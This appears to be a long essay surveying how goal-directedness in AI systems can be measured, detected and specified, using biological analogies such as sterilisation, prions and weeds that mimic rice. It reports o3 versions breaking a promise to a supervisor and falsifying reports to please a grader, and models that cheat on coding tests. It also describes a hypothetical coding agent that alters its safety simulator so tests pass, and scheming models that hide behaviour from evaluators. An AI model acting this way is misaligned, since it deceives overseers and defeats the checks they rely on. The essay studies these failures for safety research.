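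In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a working test that avoids the question of what really has goals. A thing is a candidate for having goals if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being taken out of its place and put down at random in its normal environment. A bacterium passes, as does a honeybee colony, which beekeepers routinely move. A gene fails because a cell copies it only as part of a larger piece of DNA, and a kidney fails because a surgeon has to reconnect it. Bourrat and Barron also avoid the question of which goal a candidate has by considering only survival and reproduction. Otherwise, a cheetah's goal could equally be to catch the prey in front of it or to leave offspring.

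Microbiologists study bacteria despite the dispute. In the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Filan remarked that biologists would say *E. coli* makes inferences and has goals, while their models of it are simple dynamical systems. Wentworth answered that the full models are huge and hard to interpret, much like the inside of a neural network, and that nobody has a good way to derive the agent-like description from them. This supports the argument from biology as far as prediction is concerned. "It is looking for sugar" is good enough to predict where the bacterium will swim, and microbiologists don't worry that it will behave differently after the experiment.

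Biologists' criteria for goals would also mislead anyone who applied them to AI. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a view on which a system's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. A language model has no metabolism, so on this view it has no goals of its own. But a model that deceived its testers would do the same harm whether or not the deception helped keep anything alive.

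### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose that a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes to the cheese nine times in ten. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The goal model doesn't assume that the mouse is perfect. It allows for every level of competence through a number β, and predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability

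p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

If β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more reliable. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives p = 0.9. The next step is to take the average logarithm of the probability that each model gives to what the mouse does. For the goal model this is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33,

and for random choice it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, about 0.37, is the mouse's goal-directedness in nats per choice, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the mouse makes ten choices and goes to the cheese in nine of them, the goal model gives that sequence about 40 times the probability that random choice does. A mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19, one that always goes scores 0.69, and one that goes half the time scores 0.

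The score measures how strongly a system pursues a given goal, but it is much less informative about which goal the system has. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.37, with β = −ln 3. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign easily fixes this. They found a harder problem when they had simulated agents cross a small grid to reach a target region, and enlarged the region from one square to four. The agents always behaved optimally, but their scores for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agents were aiming for the region. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high. The agents had walked to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares fitted their behaviour better than the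 true goal did.

Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final one. For example, if an agent can influence next week's profits only through tomorrow's sales, it will score at least as high for the sales as for the profits. The score also depends on what the investigator measures and on the situations in which the system acted. A low score is therefore only a lack of evidence for a goal, since the system may still be strongly directed at something nobody measured.

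Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. In their view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that no finite set of tests would completely determine the mouse's goal. But an experimenter can replace the cheese with another piece and see what the mouse does, and a decision about safety may depend on only a few such distinctions.

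MacDermott and colleagues' score also confuses wanting with ability, since a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

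(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

If random choices produce towers that average 15 cm, and a model can build 17 cm towers but builds 16 cm ones, its score is 0.5.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues had a model choose two blocks out of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well it measured, they separately asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors as large as those in its estimates.

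The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked much the same across four kinds of task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully.

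The scores are out of date, since developers have replaced all of these models, but the method still works for telling reluctance from inability. Its main limit is that it applies only to goals stated in the prompt. A model that measures too little may be acting on a preference for short answers that it acquired in training, and the score would not show this.

### Detecting a particular goal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking, a goal that nobody had put in the prompt. During much of its training, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

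Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They measured it by changing those beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a fictional world where the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model under test on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. An earlier version described only one party's preference and failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

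They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the user-pleasing model often appeared to side with the grader. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it.

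| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 to cover every pairing of parties. On average, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while their choices between other parties changed little. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. One of these, a version of gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86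 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is a substantial result, and it did not require a general definition of a goal. Højmark and colleagues named one possible goal, chose rivals to compare it with, and stated what observation would count as evidence. Their definition covers models that seek reward for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, so they did not need to decide between the two. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by type of task. Nguyen argues that conceptual rigour in AI is valuable because it provides this kind of clarity about what someone is claiming and on what evidence, not because it yields final definitions.

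The method has limits that would matter to someone approving a release. The evidence that reward-seeking grows in training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. If a new model showed no gap, it might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also recognise the false beliefs and hide its response. Above all, the method can find only goals that somebody has already thought of, so a researcher who wants to rule out every unwanted goal needs some way to recognise the others.

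Looking inside models may eventually help with that. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. When the researchers intervened against this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the representation affects the model's behavior. But the researchers knew they were looking for a grader, and representing the grader is not the same as having the goal of pleasing it.

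### Specifying the goal a system should have

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that alignment needs exact concepts for both detection and specification. He considers a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train a model to produce the good ones. This plan can fail in two ways. People will label some bad outcomes as good, so the model will learn to produce what looks good to them. And even if every label is correct, the model may end up with a different goal, as Soares feared. Wentworth wants true names for "optimiser" and "goal" so that researchers can catch the second failure by inspecting a trained model for unintended goals.

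Preventing the first failure requires a sound statement of what people value, or of some substitute such as doing what a person means, and a definition of "goal" would not provide one. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless without first defining "goal". If their account of honesty rewards statements that merely sound candid, even the best theory of what a goal is won't correct it. The harder training pushes the model to satisfy the account, the more exact the account must be, because strong optimisation tends to make a proxy diverge from what it stands for (Goodhart's law).

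## Does alignment need worst-case guarantees that biology did not?

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth illustrates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people make it a target, with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced heavy lumps of steel. Either measure would have been a fair guide to the output of a factory whose managers were just trying to make nails.

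Wentworth expects the same to happen to any rough concept used to direct a powerful AI system. Biologists seldom have this problem. A zoologist can use a rough concept of a species because birds don't change their behaviour to satisfy it. If this difference is real, biology's success with rough concepts is weak evidence that alignment researchers can rely on them too.

### Correlation and information

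Wentworth thinks some measures can hold up under strong optimisation. He calls such a measure a true name, and his example comes from electronics. Engineers building a secure device worry that its radio emissions will reveal its internal signals, so they design it so that the two have zero correlation. An eavesdropper may still learn a lot from the emissions, because correlation picks up only straight-line relationships.

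Suppose that the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device emits Y = X². Then

Cov(X, Y) = E[X³] − E[X] × E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0,

so the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that X is 0, and one who picks up a 1 knows that it isn't. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is

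I(X; Y) = −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

out of the 1.58 bits that it takes to specify X completely. If the engineers had made the mutual information zero, no analysis of the emissions could have revealed anything about X.

The example has two limitations. The guarantee covers only the channels the engineers thought of, so a device that leaks nothing by radio may still leak information through its vibrations. Also, no one can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero. If you flip two fair coins three times each, both may come up heads, heads, tails, which would suggest a connection that doesn't exist.

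Wentworth's answer to the second objection is that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Let u be the true value of an option and û a proxy that is never wrong by more than e. If option a has the highest proxy score and option b is really the best, then

u(a) ≥ û(a) − e ≥ û(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e.

If every proxy score is within 3 points of the true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 6 points worse than the best one, even if the search covers every option. A proxy that is accurate only on tested cases gives no such limit, because an untested option can have a high score and any true value.

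By this argument, alignment needs less precision than it first appears, because a concept of a goal can be slightly wrong everywhere as long as it isn't badly wrong anywhere a search will reach. Wentworth also concedes that people sometimes get robust results without a true name. For example, competition and reputation gave customers decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But he adds that people repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous effects, and that without a true name they may not see the mistake until it is too late.

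### Rare failures and deliberate searches

Suppose that a model behaves badly on one input in a million. Over a million independent random inputs, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A thousand random tests would find a one-in-a-million failure only about 0.1% of the time. Such a low failure rate would be good enough for many products, but it is much less reassuring if somebody is looking for the failure. A six-digit combination lock also opens for one code in a million. A thief who guesses at random has a 63% chance of opening it within a million guesses, but one who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 60 tries. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

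Those users were trying to break the model, but optimisation can have a similar effect without anyone hostile. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has a lot of.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
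|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the model's ordinary answers, so a developer who checked a random sample would think the reward tracked quality well. One answer drawn at random has an average quality of 0.74. If the developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84. With a hundred draws, it falls to 0.47, because the draws nearly always include the third answer, which has the highest reward.

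Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in 2023 experiments, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026). As they optimised harder against a learned model of human preferences, the score on that model kept rising, while the score on a second, "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement, peaked and then fell. The experiments therefore don't directly show what people would have thought of the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of large models, where high reward goes with real quality early on but stops doing so when the model reaches kinds of output for which the reward is no longer a good guide.

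The effect of optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recounts a result that as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. So even if a proxy is right on average, a developer could still need to know about its rarest mistakes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a developer would have to tell a very capable system about what people want. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A developer who notices a trick like this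 can forbid it, but there may be too many such tricks to list in advance.

Their theorem compares two baselines. An untrained system acting at random achieves little but does little harm, as a robot would simply fall over. A highly capable system with an arbitrary objective would usually do far worse, since it might rearrange the world to suit that objective. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between the two. To stay above it on average, the proxy must contain at least

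(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what people want. Here q is a little above the expected value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried.

This bound depends heavily on the values of V, q and p. If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, it comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large figure because they estimate that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the developer might have to specify millions or billions of them in case most are unattainable. The theorem also assumes that knowing one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting similar outcomes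 share a value, but they still treat the groups as independent, and human preferences are surely more regular than that. The theorem therefore gives a clear reason why strong optimisation could require a great deal of information, but only weak evidence of how much.

An encouraging result from the same paper is that a suitable proxy with very little information can still do better than the random baseline if optimisation pressure is low enough. This supports Shimi's option of enforcing a limit on what AI systems can do.

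### Values that steer the search

The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he argues that a grader able to withstand a superintelligent search is unnecessary and probably harder to build than an aligned AI system. He wants developers to build agents that care about a thing itself rather than a grader's evaluation of it.

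Turner's example is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If she makes the child care about whatever she would rate as hard work, the child has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so her ratings must be right for every plan the child can think of. A child who cares about working hard has no such reason. On Turner's account, values can have gaps because they steer the search for plans rather than being what the search tries to maximise. A person's love of sweets, for example, consists of many small dispositions, and someone who stopped salivating at the word "sweets" would still love them. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also avoid plans likely to corrupt its judgement, because corrupted judgement would get it less of what it values.

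Humans are the main evidence for this view. They are the only generally intelligent beings known to have human values, and they did not get those values from a flawless grader. Their judgement is also easy to exploit in principle. Suppose a genie gives you a book in which every word is optimised to convince you that it contains the solution to alignment. You would probably believe the book, and it would probably be wrong. People avoid this problem because they don't look for such books. Likewise, some inputs can make a language model misbehave, but the model doesn't have to search for them.

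Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the conflict was still present in Turner's account but harder to see. Suppose that a programmer who wants diamonds trains an AI system to value them. The system will value diamonds as it understands them, so if its concept also covers something that the programmer wouldn't count as a diamond, it may fill warehouses with that. The programmer would regard this as an exploit, even though the system would regard it as a clever way of making diamonds. Byrnes also thought that Turner's criticism applied to simple graders that nobody updates, since a grader made of a billion patterns could lose a few of them without harm, just as a person's values can. Turner later clarified that he objects to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade, not to every agent that evaluates its plans.

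Other critics explained how this pressure can arise when nobody is trying to cause harm. Many AI agents have one component that searches for plans and another that scores them. The search returns the plan with the highest score, even if that score is a mistake. Similarly, players of a tabletop game may like the person who wrote the rules, but if the rules let them make a huge explosion from bread, garlic and a healing potion, they will use it to win every battle. Turner's defenders answered that the planner is not a separate agent, so a system with roughly good values would decide how to use it and would not use it to deceive itself.

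That answer assumes that the system's values are already good in the situations where it makes such decisions, which is what a developer needs to establish. Turner's argument removes one reason for demanding perfection, because a system that isn't trying to exploit its own values won't find every flaw in them, but those values still need to generalise. There is also some evidence that training can produce the first kind of child when developers want the second. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 from later in a training run sided more with the grader.

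Some parts of a system may also need more robustness than others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that flaws are most worrying in the helper systems, such as graders and monitors, that developers use to train or check a main system, because the main system may have the ability and incentive to exploit them. An aligned main system with exploitable flaws would not necessarily be dangerous. On this view, worst-case guarantees are most valuable for the helper systems.

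### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the most ambitious way to get worst-case guarantees. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. They think testing alone cannot provide such guarantees, because it relies on test cases resembling those that arise in use, and a scheming AI system could tell them apart.

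A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe in the model for 1,000 steps has at least a 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, chance of being safe in reality.

Vague concepts cause trouble in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has borderline cases, and that a measurable proxy for it may stop tracking it when optimised. One response is to write a conservative specification, which rules out everything harmful and some harmless things too. Another is to seek a much narrower guarantee, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that AI hardware works only in certain places. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that guarantees can be limited to some modules of a system, which leaves people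 with less to control actively.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because that would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader objected that this was unfair, since a synthesiser can refuse to make certain known pathogens without simulating a body. That is true, but a list of known pathogens offers no protection against unknown ones.

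Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. One of Dalrymple's co-authors replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model might correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup if events don't match the model. This is a good answer for machinery, but it is less reassuring for an AI system that deals with people, because bounds that are both true and useful are much harder to find for them.

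The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the approach since 2024. Dickson had predicted that advances in AI would not help formal modelling much until it was too late, but AI progressed faster than the programme's founder expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that paying a special team to develop AI with the necessary skills no longer made much sense, because general models would soon have many of those skills anyway. Programme director Nora Ammann describes the new plan, as of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. It also gave less weight to its original hope that countries would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, because Ammann now considers a timely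 agreement less likely.

Cybersecurity has a precedent for worst-case guarantees. In an American military research programme, expert attackers spent a sustained period trying to break into systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter that carries people, but failed to breach those components. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to check carefully.

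### Sterilisation and prions

Applied biology also has demanding guarantees. Under widely used standards, a manufacturer may label a medical device sterile only if the chance that a living microbe remains on it is at most one in a million. Microbiologists establish this by measuring how quickly a process kills especially hardy bacterial spores and then extrapolating, not by testing millions of devices. Suppose steam at 121°C kills 90% of these spores every two minutes. If an item starts with a million spores, 12 minutes of steam reduces the expected number to one, and another 12 minutes reduces it to one in a million.

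In sterilization too, a spore counts as living if it grows, so manufacturers meet a one-in-a-million standard using an operational definition of life. The procedure resembles guaranteed safe AI in that it has a model of how microbes die, a specification of how many may survive, and a check that the sterilizer was hot enough for long enough.

Sterilisation can fail to destroy prions, which cause the fatal Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. In the 1970s, doctors in Zurich placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who had the disease. Staff cleaned the electrodes and treated them with alcohol and formaldehyde vapour, which were accepted methods at the time. The doctors then used them on two young patients with epilepsy, and both developed the disease. More than two years after the last of these operations, and after further cleaning, researchers implanted the electrodes in a chimpanzee, which also fell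 ill. Ordinary steam sterilisation doesn't reliably destroy prions either.

A test for surviving spores could not have detected prions, because prions do not grow into colonies. The doctors wanted electrodes that wouldn't infect anyone, and the absence of living microbes was a proxy for that. The proxy failed on a kind of case that nobody had used to develop it. Wentworth describes this failure of generalisation, and here it happened without any optimisation against the test.

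A precise definition of life would not have helped. Most biologists don't count prions as alive, so under a correct definition the electrodes might have counted as free of life while they were still infectious. Hospitals began to treat prions as a separate hazard. They use harsher methods, such as strong alkali and longer or hotter steam treatment, and often destroy instruments that may be contaminated.

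Evolution can do something like searching for weaknesses in a drug, though spores don't do this to a steriliser. Suppose that one tuberculosis bacterium in a hundred million happens to resist a certain drug, and that a patient carries a billion bacteria. About ten of them will survive treatment with that drug and multiply. If a second drug has the same rate of resistance and works independently, only one bacterium in ten million billion resists both, and the patient is very unlikely to carry it. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The problem in alignment of rare failures that selection will find therefore has a parallel in biology. The parallel is incomplete because bacteria cannot plan, so they don't conceal their resistance until a trial is over, as a scheming AI model might.

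### Guarantees without a definition of a goal

Sterility standards and verified software provide assurance about a stated property without requiring anyone to define a goal. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require this either. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the central AI system to be completely uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification. If this worked, a hidden goal could not lead to anything the specification forbids. A worst-case guarantee about behaviour would then be a substitute for knowing the system's goals, so needing such a guarantee would not be a reason to define them first.

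The need for precision would move to the specification. Someone would have to say exactly what the system must not do, and "harm" may be no easier to define than "goal". Marklund and colleagues' result also concerns this kind of precision, since their bound applies to information about what people want, not to a theory of what goals are.

The researcher who must approve a model would need more than this to guarantee something about the goals themselves, for instance that the model has none its developers didn't intend. Such a guarantee would have to cover every form a goal could take in a model, including forms nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, since this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. The researcher could still do without a precise definition of a goal if she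 had a conservative test that never passed a dangerous model, even if it rejected some safe ones. Nobody has such a test for goals, and it might reject every model capable enough to be useful.

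## Can AI systems be selected or designed to fall on a concept's boundary?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described what he called unnatural categories, whose boundaries depend closely on what people value. One of his examples was poison. Nobody could tell by looking at hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water that the first two belong together. People group the two by what they do to someone who swallows them, and even that grouping depends on what people care about. If one substance withers a kidney and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing, most people would call only the second a fatal poison, though both destroy an organ.

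People who use such a category don't need to know exactly where its boundary lies as long as every case is clear. Technology can create unclear cases. Terri Schiavo, an American woman, lived for fifteen years after severe brain damage, and her husband fought her parents in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. In an earlier century she would have died soon after the injury, and nobody would have had to decide whether the person she had been was still alive. Yudkowsky thought no experiment could settle that question unless people first agreed on which facts mattered.

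A powerful optimiser could produce borderline cases in bulk. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who want paperclips for their own sake. They show an AI system many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples and glue sticks, and check that it sorts new objects as they would. Later the system becomes able to make molecule-sized paperclip shapes, which the programmers never considered. They would have decided, after some agonising, that these aren't real paperclips, but the system is already filling the universe with them. Telling it to ask a person first doesn't clearly help, because "ask" and "person" have boundaries too. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a system that identifies its programmer by a DNA sequence and some brain scans, then meets a rival superintelligence that has simulated vast numbers of people who fit this description and want only to sort pebbles into correct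 heaps.

Another reader explained why this seldom troubles people in ordinary life. People build categories around the things they encounter, so two people can draw a boundary in slightly different places and never notice, because nothing they encounter falls between the two lines. If something new does fall there, they can invent a new category. Someone who has given a powerful system a goal may not get that chance, because the system acts on the old category, including the parts nobody had thought about.

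The paperclip story is less convincing now than in 2008. Today's language models can discuss molecule-sized paperclips sensibly and could guess that the programmers wouldn't want them, though a model might understand this and still not act on it. The story is also about specifying a goal, whereas a researcher deciding whether to approve a release wants to detect one. Whether a model has a goal depends mostly on how it will behave, but whether that goal is dangerous also depends on what people value, so "dangerous goal" is a partly unnatural category in Yudkowsky's sense.

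### Chance, selection and anticipation

Things can end up on a concept's boundary by chance. Horses and donkeys produced mules long before anyone proposed a definition of life that excludes mules. Such cases don't become more common once a definition exists, so biologists can list them as exceptions and keep using the definition.

Selection makes AI systems that fall on a concept's boundary more common. If people repeatedly apply a test and keep whatever passes, they accumulate systems that pass when they shouldn't, even if no part of the process understands the test.

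A system that contains a model of the test can go further and work out in advance what would pass, so it can succeed at the first attempt. Volkswagen's engineers built a simple version of this anticipation into diesel cars. The software detected the conditions of an official emissions test, partly from how the driver used the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. Engineers came up with that trick, but a sufficiently capable AI system might come up with one itself.

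Selection and anticipation don't always produce borderline cases. A Volkswagen with cheating software was clearly a polluting car on the road, but the emissions test misclassified it. With a molecule-sized paperclip, someone could know everything about the object and still be unsure whether to call it a paperclip. A precise definition would settle that case, but it wouldn't make an emissions test harder to cheat. A scheming AI model would be more like the Volkswagen, since it would plainly have a goal and the difficulty would be finding it.

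### What a test leaves behind

A made-up example shows how selection works. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 variants of something have an unwanted trait, and that a test removes 95 of them. That leaves 5 carriers beside 900 variants without the trait, so the carriers' share has fallen from 10% to about 0.6%, and the test looks like a success. But suppose also that the survivors pass on the trait in the form that the test misses, and that it gives them a 20% advantage in each round of reproduction. After n rounds their share is

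5 × 1.2ⁿ / (5 × 1.2ⁿ + 900).

| Rounds | Share with the undetected trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 29 | 52% |
| 40 | 89% |

The test was still worth using, because without it the 100 carriers would have made up half of the population after 13 rounds instead of 29. A much better test that caught 99 of the 100 carriers would have added only nine more rounds, with the one survivor's descendants reaching half after 38.

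The result depends on the test missing the same kind of carrier each time. If it instead missed a random 5% of carriers in every round, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would be multiplied by 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 each round, and the carriers would soon disappear. The trait also has to be an advantage, because if it were neutral, the carriers would stay at about 5 in 905.

AI training can meet these conditions. It makes a model's high-scoring responses more likely, which has much the same effect as inheritance. A shortcut that the grader misses can be an advantage because the model earns the reward without doing the work. Developers also select among whole models when they discard versions that fail a safety test and build on versions that pass.

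### Weeds that look like rice

Rice farmers carried out this kind of selection for about a thousand years. WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* describes a genomic study of barnyard grass, a weed that usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems. A form found in Asian rice paddies grows upright with green stems, like rice. Farmers who weeded by hand pulled up whatever stood out, so the plants that looked most like rice survived to leave seed.

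The researchers compared the genomes of rice-like and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin. The rice-like plants descend from ordinary ones, and the two separated as recently as a thousand years ago. Selection had acted on 87 genes thought to affect the plant's shape, including one that controls the angle at which its shoots grow. The date fits the Song dynasty, when a growing population depended on rice and farmers began planting a fast-ripening variety that allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may have weeded more intensively as a result, though the evidence is circumstantial.

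Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. He thought rye started as a weed in wheat fields and came to resemble wheat so closely that farmers began to grow it on purpose. At some point it must have been a real borderline case between weed and crop. "Weed" is an unnatural category, since it means a plant that somebody doesn't want.

The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines rather than weeding by hand, so looking like rice gives a weed little advantage. The ordinary form is still a major weed there, so removing the test of hand weeding kept the weed recognisable but didn't eliminate it. Other tests can select for other disguises. Camelina, a weed of flax fields, evolved seeds that winnowing couldn't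 separate from flax seeds, so farmers sowed both the next year. *Weed genomics* describes weeds that escape tillage, herbicides and hand weeding. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which covers barnyard grasses and millets from 16 rice-producing countries, found several mutations that make barnyard grass resistant to herbicides.

This mimicry caused no trouble for the concept of rice. A botanist can tell rice from barnyard grass by the ligule, a small flap where the leaf meets the stem, which rice has and barnyard grass lacks. Farmers weeded by a quick look, so selection favored weeds that looked like rice, whether or not they were genetically closer to it.

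*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account of the research behind the barnyard grass study, suggests that crop mimicry may be the only kind in which humans are the ones fooled. But selection can also defeat biologists' tests. In 2006 Swedish researchers discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests were designed to detect. Infected people tested negative, went untreated and passed the strain on. In the counties that used those tests, it came to account for between a fifth and two thirds of infections. Laboratories solved the problem without redefining chlamydia, by testing for DNA that the strain still had.

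### Interactive kinds

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "interactive kind" for a class whose members change because people classify them, unlike quarks, which stay the same however physicists classify them. A well-known example is multiple personality. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but as the diagnosis became famous in the 1970s and 1980s, the average rose to about seventeen. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) describes Hacking's account as a loop with two phases. People change in response to the label, and they can change so much that the label no longer fits and experts have to revise it.

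Hacking thought that only human kinds are interactive, because the loop requires those classified to be aware of the classification. Epoché Magazine (2018) reports two counterexamples from the philosopher Rachel Cooper. People grow marijuana in attics and wardrobes because the law classifies it as illegal, and this changes how the plants look. Farm animals also change over time as people breed them. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi pointed to bacteria. Once doctors classify a bacterium as harmful, they attack it with drugs, resistant strains survive, and the doctors have to revise their classification to include those strains. Hacking accepted that microbes respond to what people do about them, but replied that this isn't because the microbes know what people are doing.

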